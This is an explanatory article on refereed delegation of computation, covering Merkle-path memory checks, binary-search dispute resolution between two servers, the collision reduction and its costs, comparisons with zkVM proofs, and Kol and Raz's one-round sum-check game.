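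Suppose cells 0 to 7 contain the numbers 5, 0, 7, 2, 9, 4, 1 and 3. H(x, y) is the digest of x followed by y. The server hashes each cell, then hashes neighbouring digests in pairs, repeating until one digest remains. The name of each digest lists the cells it covers.

| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Single cells | h0 = H(5), h1 = H(0), h2 = H(7), h3 = H(2), h4 = H(9), h5 = H(4), h6 = H(1), h7 = H(3) |
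| Pairs | h01 = H(h0, h1), h23 = H(h2, h3), h45 = H(h4, h5), h67 = H(h6, h7) |
| Halves | h0123 = H(h01, h23), h4567 = H(h45, h67) |
| Merkle root | R = H(h0123, h4567) |

To prove to a client that knows only R that cell 5 contains 4, the server sends the number 4 and the Merkle path, which consists of h4, h67 and h0123. The client works its way up the tree:

1. It computes h5 = H(4).
2. It computes h45 = H(h4, h5).
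3. It computes h4567 = H(h45, h67).
4. It computes H(h0123, h4567) and compares the result with R.

The cell's position determines the order in which the client joins the digests. Cell 5 is on the right of its pair, so h4 goes on the left. A server therefore can't pass off the contents of cell 4 as those of cell 5. The client also requires exactly three digests, because a server could otherwise use a shorter path to present a digest from inside the tree as a cell.

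The client can use the same path to compute the new root after a write. If 13 replaces 4 in cell 5, then h5, h45, h4567 and R change. The three digests in the path stay the same, since none of them covers cell 5. The client computes H(13) and repeats the calculation with the same path to get the new root, R′, without seeing the other seven cells.

The client must check the path against the old root before using it to compute the new one. Nehab and Teixeira require this check for every write, even if the step ignores the old contents. Otherwise a server could send a false h0123, and the new root would stand for a memory in which cells 0 to 3 had also changed.

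With a Merkle tree, a client can run an entire program using a single untrusted server as its memory. It keeps only the root, checks each cell it reads and updates the root after each write. But it still has to run every step itself because, as van den Hooff and colleagues point out, data structures of this kind outsource storage without reducing the client's computation. With the second server and the binary search, the client has to run only one step.

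### The short configuration

During the search, the servers describe each configuration in a short form. For a Turing machine, the short configuration consists of the control state, the head position and the Merkle root of the memory. For an ordinary processor, the registers (a few storage cells inside the processor, including one with the address of the next instruction) replace the control state and head position. Nehab and Teixeira also put the registers in the Merkle tree, so one root covers the complete state.

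A server can hash the parts of a short configuration together and send a single digest per query. *Specular* describes these digests as binding commitments, meaning a server can't later claim the same digest stands for different data. When the search ends, a server sends the parts of the agreed short configuration, and the client checks that they hash to the agreed digest.

The client must also connect the digests to the program's answer and its input. Before the search, each server opens its final digest by sending the final short configuration, which must be in a halting state, and a Merkle path for the cell that contains the answer. The client rejects a server that can't show its own answer this way.

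The client could compute the Merkle root of the starting memory, which contains the input, or ask the servers for it. If both servers report the same root, it is correct, because one of them is honest. If the roots differ, the client asks each server for the two digests below its root, checks that they hash to that root, and moves to one on which the servers disagree. It repeats this until it reaches a single cell, then compares the servers' claims about that cell with the input. Kong and colleagues' protocol resolves disagreements about the starting memory this way, so the client never has to hash its whole input.

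### Checking the disputed step

Suppose that at each step a machine replaces the number x in the current cell by 3x + 1 mod 17 and then moves one cell to the right. The servers agree on the configuration after step 5, in which the control state is "running", the head is at cell 5 and the memory is as shown in the table, with root R. They disagree on the configuration after step 6. Cell 5 held 4, so the honest server now has 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 there, while the dishonest server claims 12.

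1. The client sees from the agreed short configuration that the head is at cell 5, and asks one of the servers for that cell.
2. The server sends the number 4 and the path h4, h67, h0123.
3. The client checks the path against R.
4. The client runs the step. It writes 13, moves the head to cell 6 and leaves the control state at "running".
5. It computes the new root R′ from H(13) and the same path.
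6. It hashes the new short configuration and compares the digest with both servers' claims.

The result matches the honest server's claim, so the dishonest server loses. It would also lose if it had the correct memory but reported the head at cell 7, because the digest covers the head's position too.

It doesn't matter which server supplies the cell. If the dishonest server sends the true contents, the client computes the true result and rejects that server's claim. If it sends false contents, the path doesn't lead to R. The verdict depends on what the client finds:

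- If the client's result matches one server's claim, the other server loses.
- If the server that has to supply the cell sends an invalid path or misses the time limit, that server loses. An honest server can always send a valid path, because it has run the program and can reconstruct the memory behind R.
- If the result matches neither claim, both servers lose. This can happen only when neither is honest, unless someone has found a collision.

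Nehab and Teixeira use a simpler rule. The client questions only one server, which wins if its data lead to its own claim and loses otherwise. An honest server wins whether or not the client questions it. But if both servers are dishonest, the one the client doesn't question can win without having its claim checked.

To execute one instruction, a processor usually accesses several memory cells. It reads the instruction, then reads the numbers it needs and writes a result. In Nehab and Teixeira's protocol, the server sends an access log that lists these reads and writes in order, each with its address, the current contents and a Merkle path. The client uses its own copy of the processor's rules to work out which address comes next and rejects the log if the entry has a different one, so the server can't influence which cells the client looks at. After each write, the client updates the root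 and checks the next entry against the new root.

To test their implementation, Nehab and Teixeira programmed dishonest machines to change the memory, a register or the next instruction at a chosen step. The machines could also alter the access log to hide the change. A single honest machine defeated hundreds of them. The test is evidence that the code follows the protocol, but the dishonest machines did not try to find collisions, so the argument for soundness depends on a proof.

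### Cheating requires a collision

A dishonest server can never beat an honest one when the servers send whole configurations, but if they send digests instead, it can win only by producing a collision. The proof is a reduction that turns any server that beats an honest one into a method of finding collisions.

Suppose a dishonest server wins in the example. As in the search with whole configurations, the report both servers agree on after step 5 is true, and so is the honest server's report after step 6. Since the client runs the step correctly, its result can differ from the honest server's report only if it starts from false data that passed the check.

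To make the client write 12, the dishonest server has to convince it that cell 5 contained 15, because 3 × 15 + 1 = 46, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. The server sends 15 and a path of its own choice: g4, g67 and g0123. From these the client computes g5 = H(15), g45 = H(g4, g5) and g4567 = H(g45, g67). The path passes only if H(g0123, g4567) = R. Comparing it with the true path from the root down must reveal a collision:

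1. R is the digest of both (g0123, g4567) and (h0123, h4567). If the two pairs differ, they are a collision.
2. If they are the same, then g4567 = h4567, which is the digest of both (g45, g67) and (h45, h67). If these pairs differ, they are a collision.
3. If they are the same, then g45 = h45, which is the digest of both (g4, g5) and (h4, h5). If these pairs differ, they are a collision.
4. If they are the same, then g5 = h5, so H(15) = H(4), and the numbers 15 and 4 are a collision.

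The argument works for a tree of any depth. It also applies if the server sends the true contents with a false digest in the path to try to corrupt the new root. If the server misstates the control state or the head position in the agreed short configuration, two different short configurations have the same digest, which is also a collision.

A dishonest server could also try to avoid the search by reporting the honest server's final digest with a different answer. It would then need a path showing a false value in the answer cell, and comparing that path with the honest server's would reveal a collision in the same way.

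Anyone with a program for such a server could use it to find collisions. They would run the program, play the client and the honest server themselves, and compare the paths at the end. Every win for the dishonest server would give them a collision. The dishonest server's chance of winning is therefore no greater than the chance of finding a collision with the combined work of all three parties.

Kong and colleagues prove a variant of this result. An honest server never loses in their protocol, but a collision could make both servers win, so the client would not know which answer to accept. They show that the probability of this is below 1/1,024 if the dishonest servers run for at most 2^((n−15)/2) steps, or about 2¹²⁰ for n = 256. A server with unlimited computing power could search until it found a collision, so the protocol is computationally sound but not statistically sound.

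### Why the hash comes from a family

No single fixed function can meet the formal definition of collision resistance. Some pair of different inputs x and x′ has the same digest, so there is a very short program that prints x and x′. The definition covers all efficient programs, including this one, even if nobody knows how to write it. When the client uses a random key to select the function, the adversary needs a collision for that particular key, and no program of feasible size can store one for every possible key.

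*Multi-collision Resistance* instead proposes keeping the function fixed and weakening the requirement. An efficient adversary may produce some colliding inputs, but not many more than the adversary's designer could have stored in it beforehand.

In Kong and colleagues' protocol, the client draws the key and sends it to the servers with the program. The key doesn't have to be secret, but a server must not choose it, because the server could pick a key for which it already knows a collision. It also helps if the client fixes the program and the input before drawing the key. Otherwise, someone who can influence the input might put one half of a known collision in it and use the other half during a dispute.

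In practice, many systems use a fixed function such as SHA-3, Nehab and Teixeira's example. The reduction is still useful, because a server that beat an honest one would reveal a collision in SHA-3, and nobody is known to have found one. According to *Refereed delegation of computation*, the protocol works with any collision-resistant family, so if one hash function is found to be weak, the client can replace it without changing the rest of the protocol.

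### Commitments to single configurations are enough

Because a digest covers only one configuration, a dishonest server can still make up its reports as the search goes on. The proof still works without making the servers commit to their whole traces beforehand, because the agreed digest commits the dishonest server to the true memory, whatever trace it intended to report, and the client calculates the next digest itself. The dishonest server loses in the same way even if its disputed digest is 32 random bytes rather than the digest of a real memory.

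Some protocols require a commitment to the whole trace for other reasons. Kong and colleagues add an upper tree whose T leaves are the Merkle roots of the successive configurations, and each server submits the root of this larger tree with its answer. A lazy server could guess a yes-or-no answer half the time, but it can't guess the root. Nehab and Teixeira use a similar tree in disputes among many servers, so that several servers can safely defend the same claim. Both designs require the servers to do more hashing.

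### A dispute over a trillion steps

For a program that runs for T = 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion) with 2³⁰ memory cells and 32-byte digests, the search takes 40 queries. Each server answers each query with one digest.

| Data | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Digests from both servers during the search | 40 × 2 × 32 | 2,560 |
| One Merkle path | 30 × 32 | 960 |

The cell's contents and the agreed short configuration add less than 100 bytes. Each server also sends a 960-byte path to show its answer before the search, so the total is less than 6 kilobytes if the last step uses one cell. With 16-byte cells, the memory is about 16 gigabytes, and sending whole configurations would take more than a terabyte.

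To check the last step, the client computes 31 hashes for the old root and 31 for the new one. An instruction that uses four cells needs four paths, or 3,840 bytes. Doubling the memory adds 32 bytes to each path, and doubling the number of steps adds one query, or 64 bytes. In Nehab and Teixeira's notation, the client's effort grows as k log t + k log s, where k is the size of a digest, t the number of steps and s the size of the memory.

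Digests of 16 bytes would halve these figures. But by the formula t²/2ⁿ, an adversary might then find a collision after about 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. With 32-byte digests, the adversary would need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

### Rechecking the verdict

The client makes no secret choices during the dispute. The key is public, each query follows from the earlier replies, and the final check is a fixed calculation. Anyone who has the program, the input, the key and the transcript can therefore repeat the client's work and will reach the same verdict. The servers should sign their messages so that the client can't invent a reply.

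The exchange can also be public, since seeing the honest server's reports doesn't help a dishonest one. Nehab and Teixeira say collision-resistant hashing removes the need for private channels, which the earlier refereed protocol required.

If the final check shows that one server's claim is wrong, the transcript is evidence against that server even for a reader who trusts neither server. The server reported two successive configurations, and the later one doesn't follow from the earlier. The transcript doesn't prove that the other server's answer is correct unless the reader also assumes that one of the two servers was honest.

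When a server loses by missing a time limit, the verdict is harder to check afterwards because a transcript can't show whether the server stayed silent or the client discarded its reply. Blockchain dispute systems, such as the one in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, avoid this problem by having many computers record the messages and recompute the verdict.

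## What does the protocol cost in practice?

In a dispute, the client receives a few kilobytes and computes a few dozen hashes. The servers do most of the work, since they have to run the program, hash its memory and return to earlier configurations when the client asks about them.

### When the servers agree

If both servers return the same answer, the client accepts it, and the computation has run twice instead of once. If the servers send only their answers, the second run is the only overhead.

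In the version that Nehab and Teixeira describe, each server also submits the Merkle root of its final memory. They consider this overhead negligible, which is reasonable for a long computation with a modest memory, but a large memory can make it significant. A tree over 2³⁰ cells contains about 2³¹ digests. If computing one digest takes as long as 500 steps of the program (the true figure depends on the processor and the hash function), building the tree takes about as long as running the program for 2⁴⁰ steps. The client can spare the servers this work by comparing their answers first and asking for roots only if the answers differ.

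### The honest server's work in a dispute

A server that kept only its answer has to rerun parts of the program to reach the configurations the client asks about. If it keeps a copy of the last agreed configuration and restarts from there, each query takes half as many steps as the one before. When T is a power of 2, the total is

T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … + 1 = T − 1.

The dispute therefore adds at most one more run to the server's work. Without the saved copy, the server would have to restart from the input for each query. If the disputed step is near the end, it would run T/2 steps, then 3T/4, then 7T/8, and so on. For 40 queries this adds up to about 39 full runs, which is more than a month for a program that takes a day.

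The server must also hash its memory at each query. Nehab and Teixeira give its total effort as t + ks log t, where t is the number of steps, s the size of the memory and k the size of a digest. The second term can be larger than the first. With 2³⁰ cells and 500 steps per digest, building 40 complete trees takes almost as long as running the computation 40 more times.

The server can avoid most of that hashing because it runs fewer steps for each successive query, which limits how many cells it can change. Before query j, it runs T/2ʲ steps from the agreed configuration. If each step writes to at most one cell, at most T/2ʲ cells can change. A server that keeps the tree for the agreed configuration only has to recompute the digests above those cells. In the example, each of the first ten queries may require a complete tree, but the steps before the eleventh can change at most half the cells,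 those before the twelfth at most a quarter, and the single step before the last query at most one. The 40 queries need no more hashing than 12 complete trees. Programs usually write to the same cells many times, so the real figure should be lower.

The server also has to store the tree, which takes 64 gigabytes with 32-byte digests, four times as much as the memory it describes. Hashing the memory in blocks of 1,024 bytes instead of 16-byte cells shrinks the tree to one gigabyte, but the client then has to receive a whole block for each cell it looks at in the final check.

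A server could instead update the tree after every step, so that the root is always ready. Each write would then change 31 digests. At 500 steps per digest, that adds 15,500 steps' worth of work to each write, and a one-day program would take about 42 years if every step were a write. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) likewise puts the work of updating the hash several orders of magnitude above that of a simple step. The search in a dispute between two servers uses only 40 roots, so the servers don't need one for every step.

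### Saving checkpoints

A server can shorten a dispute by saving some configurations during the original run. Arun and colleagues have each server save N of them at regular intervals. When a dispute arises, the servers send the hashes of these checkpoints, and the client finds the interval in which they diverge. The servers rerun only that interval, saving N checkpoints inside it, and repeat the process until a single step remains. The part of the program that they rerun is

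1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

For a program that takes a day and uses 16 gigabytes of memory, the trade-off looks like this:

| Checkpoints saved in the original run | Storage | Longest recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 GB, during a dispute only | 24 hours |
| 20 | 320 GB | 76 minutes |
| 100 | 1.6 TB | 15 minutes |

The server has to save the checkpoints before it is clear whether anyone will dispute the result. If disputes are rare, keeping none and occasionally repeating the whole run may take fewer resources. Checkpoints are more useful when the client sets short deadlines.

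### Fewer rounds, longer messages

As in TrueBit, the client can ask both servers for several evenly spaced configurations per round instead of one. Asking for k − 1 configurations splits the range into k parts, and the client continues with a part where the servers agree at the start and disagree at the end.

Each round divides the range by k, so the search takes log T / log k rounds, rounded up. Each server sends k − 1 digests per round. For T = 2⁴⁰ and 32-byte digests, the costs are:

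| Parts per round (k) | Rounds | Digests from each server | Bytes from each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 1,920 |
| 32 | 8 | 248 | 7,936 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 4,092 | 130,944 |
| 2²⁰ | 2 | 2,097,150 | about 67 million |

Going from 2 parts to 32 cuts the number of rounds from 40 to 8 and adds less than 7 kilobytes per server. Going from eight rounds to four makes the messages more than 16 times as long. Binary search (2 parts) sends the fewest digests, but for most clients a few extra kilobytes matter less than waiting for 32 extra rounds.

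A larger k also makes more work for the servers. When k is 32, they have to hash 248 configurations instead of 40, although they can again hash only the parts of memory that changed. They also need more storage. A server doesn't know which of the 32 parts the client will choose, so to continue without delay it must keep a copy of the configuration at the start of each one. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the copies take up 512 gigabytes. If the server keeps only the last agreed configuration, it has to rerun the computation from there to the chosen part, which adds at most one more execution over the whole dispute.

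Arun and colleagues dropped binary search for this stage of their protocol. With fewer than 100 checkpoints at each level, they found it more efficient to send all the hashes in one message.

Rounds are especially burdensome when the client is a blockchain, because each move incurs a fee and can be delayed. According to *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025), a binary search over an execution trace takes 21 moves per player in its setting, and developers commonly allow two weeks for a dispute, one week for each player. The allowance is long because an attacker may be able to keep an honest player's messages off the ledger. Nehab and colleagues take a week as the usual estimate of how long this could last on Ethereum. If every move had its own one-week deadline, a dispute with 21 moves per player could last 42 weeks. Many systems therefore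 use something like a chess clock, which gives each player a fixed total time for all its moves. With such a clock, using fewer rounds doesn't change the longest possible wait, but it reduces the fees for recording moves.

When the dispute is about whether an item belongs to a Merkle tree, the players in the same 2025 paper search down the tree instead of searching the trace. This takes 4 moves per player instead of 21, and the players need only the tree's digests rather than a program's intermediate states.

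### Quin and a later measurement

Canetti and colleagues built the first implementation, Quin, for Windows programs on x86 processors. Adapting the protocol from Turing machines to these processors requires servers that can stop a program after an exact number of steps, read its registers and memory, and get the same contents on every run. The 2011 paper cites tools including DynInst and Pin, which can insert extra code into a running program, and PyEmu, a Python emulator of Intel's 32-bit processors.

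The team tested several parameter settings on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed delegation of computation* concludes in its abstract that the protocol is practical and "efficient for both the servers and for the client". This is the team's own assessment, given without figures, so it doesn't show how much slower a program ran under Quin.

Nehab and Teixeira published more specific numbers in 2022. Their test program, which calculated electricity bills for 100 households, took 10,248,000,888 instructions under Linux on an emulated RISC-V processor. On one core of a server processor, the run took 109 seconds without intermediate hashing and 250 seconds with a hash of the state every 2²⁴ instructions. They report this as an overhead of 150%, but the two times give about 130%. With eight cores sharing the hashing, the run took 163 seconds, an overhead of 50%.

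These times include hashing that a dispute between only two servers doesn't need. The server hashed its state about 611 times because this version of the protocol requires each server to commit to a sequence of configurations before any dispute begins. This added 141 seconds, or about 0.23 seconds per hash. A binary search over the same program takes 34 queries, so at that rate hashing would add about 8 seconds to a recomputation of at most 109 seconds. The early queries might take longer, since more of the memory can change between them, but for this program hashing would probably take much less time than rerunning the instructions.

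A full dispute between two claims took about 8 minutes on one core, or 4 minutes with eight cores. On one core, that is more than four times as long as the original run. The servers in this design had to produce new sequences of hashes at three finer levels as the search narrowed to a single instruction. Nehab and Teixeira describe the load on the client as insignificant.

The emulator may be the largest source of overhead. It executed about 94 million instructions per second on a 2.5 GHz processor. Such a core can often complete one or more instructions per clock cycle when it runs a program directly, so emulation probably slowed the program by a factor of 25 or more. This slowdown occurs on every run, whether or not anyone disputes the result. A system that gets reproducible results without an emulator, for example by restricting what programs may do, can avoid most of it.

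### Compared with a proof from one server

With a single server, the client needs one execution and one cryptographic proof. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* reports that direct implementations of the theory would have taken thousands of years to produce and check a proof. When the survey was first issued in 2013, the best prover took only 10 to 100 times as long as running the computation, but it handled only computations made up of similar parallel blocks. Systems for more general programs had higher overhead, and the client had to do heavy setup work that was worthwhile only over many runs.

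Developers can now prove that they ran an ordinary program correctly by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), an emulator that records the program's execution trace and produces a short proof that the trace is correct. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) measured 58 programs on two zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, using a powerful graphics card for the proofs. Programs that finish in milliseconds when run directly took seconds to hours on the zkVMs.

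Their figures for RISC Zero, with no compiler optimisation, show how much the cost varies:

| | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating the program and recording its trace | 0.34 s | 4.51 s | 158 s |
| Producing the proof | 3.83 s | 60.85 s | 2,071 s |

Standard compiler optimisation improved both times by more than 40%, a useful gain but small compared with the gap to direct execution. Gassmann and colleagues also had to reduce the inputs of several programs to make proving feasible, so full-sized inputs would take longer.

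Part of the gap comes from emulation, which Nehab and Teixeira's protocol also requires. On average, producing a proof took about 13 times as long as emulating the program. For a refereed protocol that runs inside an emulator, this comparison is fairer than one with direct execution, but it understates the extra computation that proving requires because only the proofs used the graphics card.

Suppose one execution takes 1 unit of work and producing a proof takes P units. A single server that proves its result then does 1 + P units of work. Two servers do 2 units if they agree. If they disagree, each reruns at most the whole program, so the total is at most 4 units plus the hashing. Using two servers therefore takes less work whenever P is greater than 1 and the servers agree. Even if every job led to a dispute, it would take less work for any P above 3 plus the hashing. At P = 13, this holds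 as long as the hashing takes less than 10 units, and at P = 1,000 the hashing hardly matters. For a single client with a long computation and two servers that it can reasonably expect not to collude, a second execution is a much better choice than a proof.

A proof can be cheaper when many clients want the same result, because a server has to produce it only once and anyone can check it without trusting any server. If each of n clients hires its own two servers, together they pay for 2n executions. With P = 1,000, a proof becomes cheaper once there are more than about 500 clients. Clients that are all willing to rely on the same two servers can share the cost of hiring them, so the proof's advantage depends on how far the clients trust the same companies.

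A proof can also be the better choice for a short program. If proving takes four seconds, the client may spend more on finding a second independent company than on the proof. On a blockchain, a result with a proof is also final as soon as the blockchain has checked the proof, while an undisputed result in a refereed system has to wait until the time for challenges runs out. A client that hires two servers directly can accept the result as soon as both answers arrive and match.

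*Dave* combines the two methods. The players search for a "fat" step containing many instructions, rather than a single instruction, and a proof then establishes the result of that step. If a fat step contained 2²⁰ instructions, a program of 2⁴⁰ instructions would have 2²⁰ such steps. The search would take 20 queries instead of 40, and a server would have to prove about a million instructions rather than a trillion. The server would also hash its state only once per fat step, which makes it practical to commit to the whole trace in advance. The players need a proof only when there is a dispute.

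## Can two servers be refereed in one round without cryptography?

If the computation is a shallow circuit, the client can settle a dispute without a hash function by tracing the disagreement back from the output. Suppose the servers disagree about the last gate. The client asks both for the values of the two gates that feed it, and rejects a server whose two values don't produce the output it claimed. If both servers pass, they must disagree about at least one of the two gates, and the client repeats the question for that gate. After d questions, where d is the circuit's depth, the disagreement has reached an input bit, which the client can look up. The honest server always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

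This takes d rounds, because each question depends on the answers to the previous one. In a one-round protocol, the client must send all its questions before it sees any answers, so it can't search for a disputed gate. It needs a question that is likely to expose a mistake anywhere in a layer. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and independently Kol and Raz, created such questions by turning each layer into a polynomial and comparing its values at random points.

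### A layer as a polynomial

Suppose a layer has three gates with the values 1, 0 and 1. The only polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes these values at t = 0, 1 and 2 is (t − 1)², the layer's low-degree extension. If arithmetic is modulo 17, the polynomial is also defined at 14 other points.

A server that falsely claims the middle gate is 1 has the layer 1, 1, 1, whose extension is the constant 1. The first nine values of the two extensions are:

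| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True layer, (t − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| False layer, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layers differ at one of three gates, but their extensions differ at 15 of 17 points, all except t = 0 and t = 2.

Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree on at most D points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most D, and each point r where it is zero contributes a factor (t − r), so there are at most D such points. The argument works modulo any prime, because every number except 0 then has an inverse. The numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, written F, with |F| elements.

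The value of the extension at a random point can therefore replace the digest of a layer. In the example, a false layer has the same value as the true one with probability at most 2/17, and a larger field makes this less likely. But unlike a hash function, the extension gives no protection if the server knows the client's point in advance. The layers 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1 both have the value 1 at t = 2, and such a pair is easy to construct for any other point. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the server being tested as long as the client keeps the point secret from it.

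With one variable, a layer of a million gates would have an extension of degree almost a million. Kol and Raz keep the degree low by using several variables. They label each gate with m coordinates from the set H = {0, …, h − 1}. The low-degree extension is the unique polynomial in m variables that has degree at most h − 1 in each variable and equals each gate's value at that gate's label.

For a circuit with s wires, Kol and Raz set h to log₂ s, rounded up, and choose the smallest m for which hᵐ is at least s. They use the smallest field with at least 12mh³ elements. If s is 2²⁰ (about a million), then h = 20 and m = 5, because 20⁴ is 160,000 and 20⁵ is 3.2 million. The field then has about 480,000 elements. The extension's total degree, which is the largest sum of exponents in any one term, is at most 5 × 19 = 95.

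The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the rule about D points to several variables. Two different polynomials of total degree D agree at a random point with probability at most D/|F|. In a circuit with a million wires, the extensions of two different layers therefore agree at a random point with probability at most 95/480,000, or about one in 5,000.

The client knows the true values of only the input layer and needs the servers for the other layers. It can compute the input's extension at any point as a weighted sum of the input bits, where the weights depend only on the point. This takes n · polylog(n) time, where n is the length of the input and polylog(n) is some power of log n.

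### A sum too long for the client

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's single-server proof system provides the link between one layer and the next. Kol and Raz number the layers from 0 (the output) to d (the input) and write Ṽᵢ for the extension of layer i.

Each gate's value is a simple polynomial in the values of the two gates that feed it. If those values are a and b, an AND gate gives ab and an OR gate gives a + b − ab. Kol and Raz add a gate to every layer that always has the value 1, so that they can also write a single a as a product of two gates, a · 1. The value of Ṽᵢ at a point z is a weighted sum of the gates in layer i, which makes it a sum of products of pairs of gates in layer i + 1:

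Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ β̃ᵢ(z, w₀, w₁) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₀) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₁)

The sum runs over all pairs of labels w₀ and w₁. The factor β̃ᵢ describes how the circuit connects the two layers and doesn't depend on the input. All three factors are low-degree polynomials, so their product Φᵢ is defined at every point of the field, not just at the labels. Φᵢ has degree at most 2(h − 1) in each variable.

If the client had the value of Ṽᵢ₊₁ at every label, it could compute Ṽᵢ(z) from this formula, but the sum has h²ᵐ terms. For the circuit with a million wires, that is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

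A sum-check protocol reduces the sum to a single term. The 2m coordinates of w₀ and w₁ are the variables x₁, x₂, …, x₂ₘ. A partial sum fixes the first few variables and adds up the terms for all values of the others in H. Each partial sum is the sum of h partial sums that fix one more variable. With one server, the client fixes one variable at a time to a random number in F. The client must keep the number secret until the server has sent a polynomial for that variable, because a server that knew the number could send a false polynomial with the right value there. A single layer therefore takes 2m rounds.

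### The one-round sum-check game

Feige and Kilian found a way to ask two competing servers all the questions at once. The client sends one server a point and the other a curve through that point. The curve gives a point for every number t in F, with coordinates that are polynomials in t. The second server returns the partial sums along the entire curve as a polynomial in t. The client then compares the two replies at the point they share, and the second server doesn't know which point of its curve that is.

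The first server's replies need testing too, so the referee sends it lines instead of single points. The referee links the lines and curves in a chain and tests each server's reply at a point that only the other server could identify.

For a small example, let H = {0, 1}, let all arithmetic be modulo 17, and let the disputed quantity be the sum of

g(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂

over the four points with coordinates 0 or 1. The four values are 3, 5, 4 and 10, so the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 5. The partial sum that fixes x₁ is g₁(x₁) = g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) = 8 + 6x₁.

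Following Kol and Raz, call the server that receives curves P₁ and the server that receives lines P₀. The client prepares the questions as follows:

1. It chooses a random curve C₁ of degree 2 that gives 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. Here it is C₁(t) = t².
2. It chooses a secret number γ₁ = 3, where C₁ gives 9, and draws a random line D₁ that starts at 9. Here it is D₁(t) = 9 + 2t.
3. It chooses a secret number δ₁ = 5, where D₁ gives 19, or 2 modulo 17.
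4. It chooses a random curve C₂ of degree 2 that passes through (2, 0) at t = 0 and (2, 1) at t = 1. Here it is C₂(t) = (t² − t + 2, 2t² − t).
5. It chooses γ₂ = 4, where C₂ gives (14, 11), and draws a random line from there, D₂(t) = (14 + t, 11 + 3t).
6. It chooses δ₂ = 6, where D₂ gives (3, 12).

The client sends the curves C₁ and C₂ to P₁ and the lines D₁ and D₂ to P₀. The correct replies are:

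| Sender | Reply | Correct polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | T₁(t) = g₁(C₁(t)) | 6t² + 8 |
| P₁ | T₂(t) = g(C₂(t)) | 8t⁴ + 5t³ + 8t² + 6t + 5 |
| P₀ | Q₀, the complete sum | 5 |
| P₀ | Q₁(t) = g₁(D₁(t)) | 12t + 11 |
| P₀ | Q₂(t) = g(D₂(t)) | 12t² + 15t + 9 |

The client starts with the only value it can compute alone, g(3, 12) = 4, and works back to the complete sum:

| Check | Values modulo 17 | Server to blame if it fails |
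|---|---|---|
| Q₂(6) = g(3, 12) | 4 = 4 | P₀ |
| T₂(4) = Q₂(0) | 9 = 9 | P₁ |
| Q₁(5) = T₂(0) + T₂(1) | 3 = 5 + 15 | P₀ |
| T₁(3) = Q₁(0) | 11 = 11 | P₁ |
| Q₀ = T₁(0) + T₁(1) | 5 = 8 + 14 | P₀ |

Suppose P₁ wants the client to accept 6 as the sum. The correct polynomials would lead the client to 5, but P₁ could instead send T₁(t) = 3t² + t + 1, which gives 1 + 5 = 6 in the last check. This false polynomial agrees with the correct one, 6t² + 8, at t = 2 and t = 4. But the client compares the servers at t = 3, where the false polynomial gives 14 and P₀'s reply gives 11, so it blames P₁. No false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the correct one at more than two points. Since γ₁ is equally likely to be any of the 15 numbers outside H, P₁ gets such a polynomial past the check with probability at most 2/15.

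P₁ can't work out γ₁ from its questions. It can tell from C₂ that the line D₁ passes through 2, but the line leaves C₁ in a random direction, so 2 was as likely as any other number, whatever γ₁ was. Similarly, P₀ can't work out δ₁. It knows that D₂ starts at (14, 11), but C₂ has a random bend, so every starting point was equally likely, whatever δ₁ was.

### From one layer to the whole circuit

The last step of the sum-check leaves the client with one term of the sum to compute, which requires the values of Ṽᵢ₊₁ at two points, w₀ and w₁. Starting a new sum-check for each point would double the number of points at every layer.

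Kol and Raz avoid the doubling with another curve. The client draws a random curve Zᵢ₊₁ of degree 2 that passes through w₀ at 0 and w₁ at 1. It chooses a secret number ζᵢ₊₁ and computes the curve's point there, zᵢ₊₁. P₁ receives the curve and returns Uᵢ₊₁, the polynomial for the layer's values along it. P₀ receives only the point, where the next sum-check begins. Once Uᵢ₊₁ has passed a check at ζᵢ₊₁, the client can evaluate it at 0 and 1 to get the layer's values at w₀ and w₁.

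The client can draw all these curves, from the output layer to the input layer, without any replies. For each layer i, the exchange consists of the following items, where l runs from 1 to 2m. (Kol and Raz also attach the layer number to C, D, T and Q.)

| | P₁ | P₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Position in layer i | The curve Zᵢ | The point zᵢ on that curve |
| Questions for the sum-check | The curves Cₗ | The lines Dₗ |
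| Reply | Tₗ(r, t), the partial sums for position Zᵢ(r) at Cₗ(t), and Uᵢ(r) = Ṽᵢ(Zᵢ(r)) | Qₗ(t), the partial sums for position zᵢ at Dₗ(t), and the complete sum Q₀ |
| Numbers the server must not learn | ζᵢ and γₗ | δₗ |

The polynomials Tₗ now have two variables because P₁ doesn't know which point of Zᵢ the client is interested in, and so has to cover all of them. The client can give either server either role. Each server includes its claimed output in its reply, so the client learns in the same round whether the servers agree. If they do, it accepts the output. Otherwise it checks the polynomials, starting from the input:

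1. It computes v_d, the value of the input's extension at z_d.
2. For each layer i from d − 1 to 0, it checks that Uᵢ₊₁(ζᵢ₊₁) = vᵢ₊₁. If not, it blames P₁.
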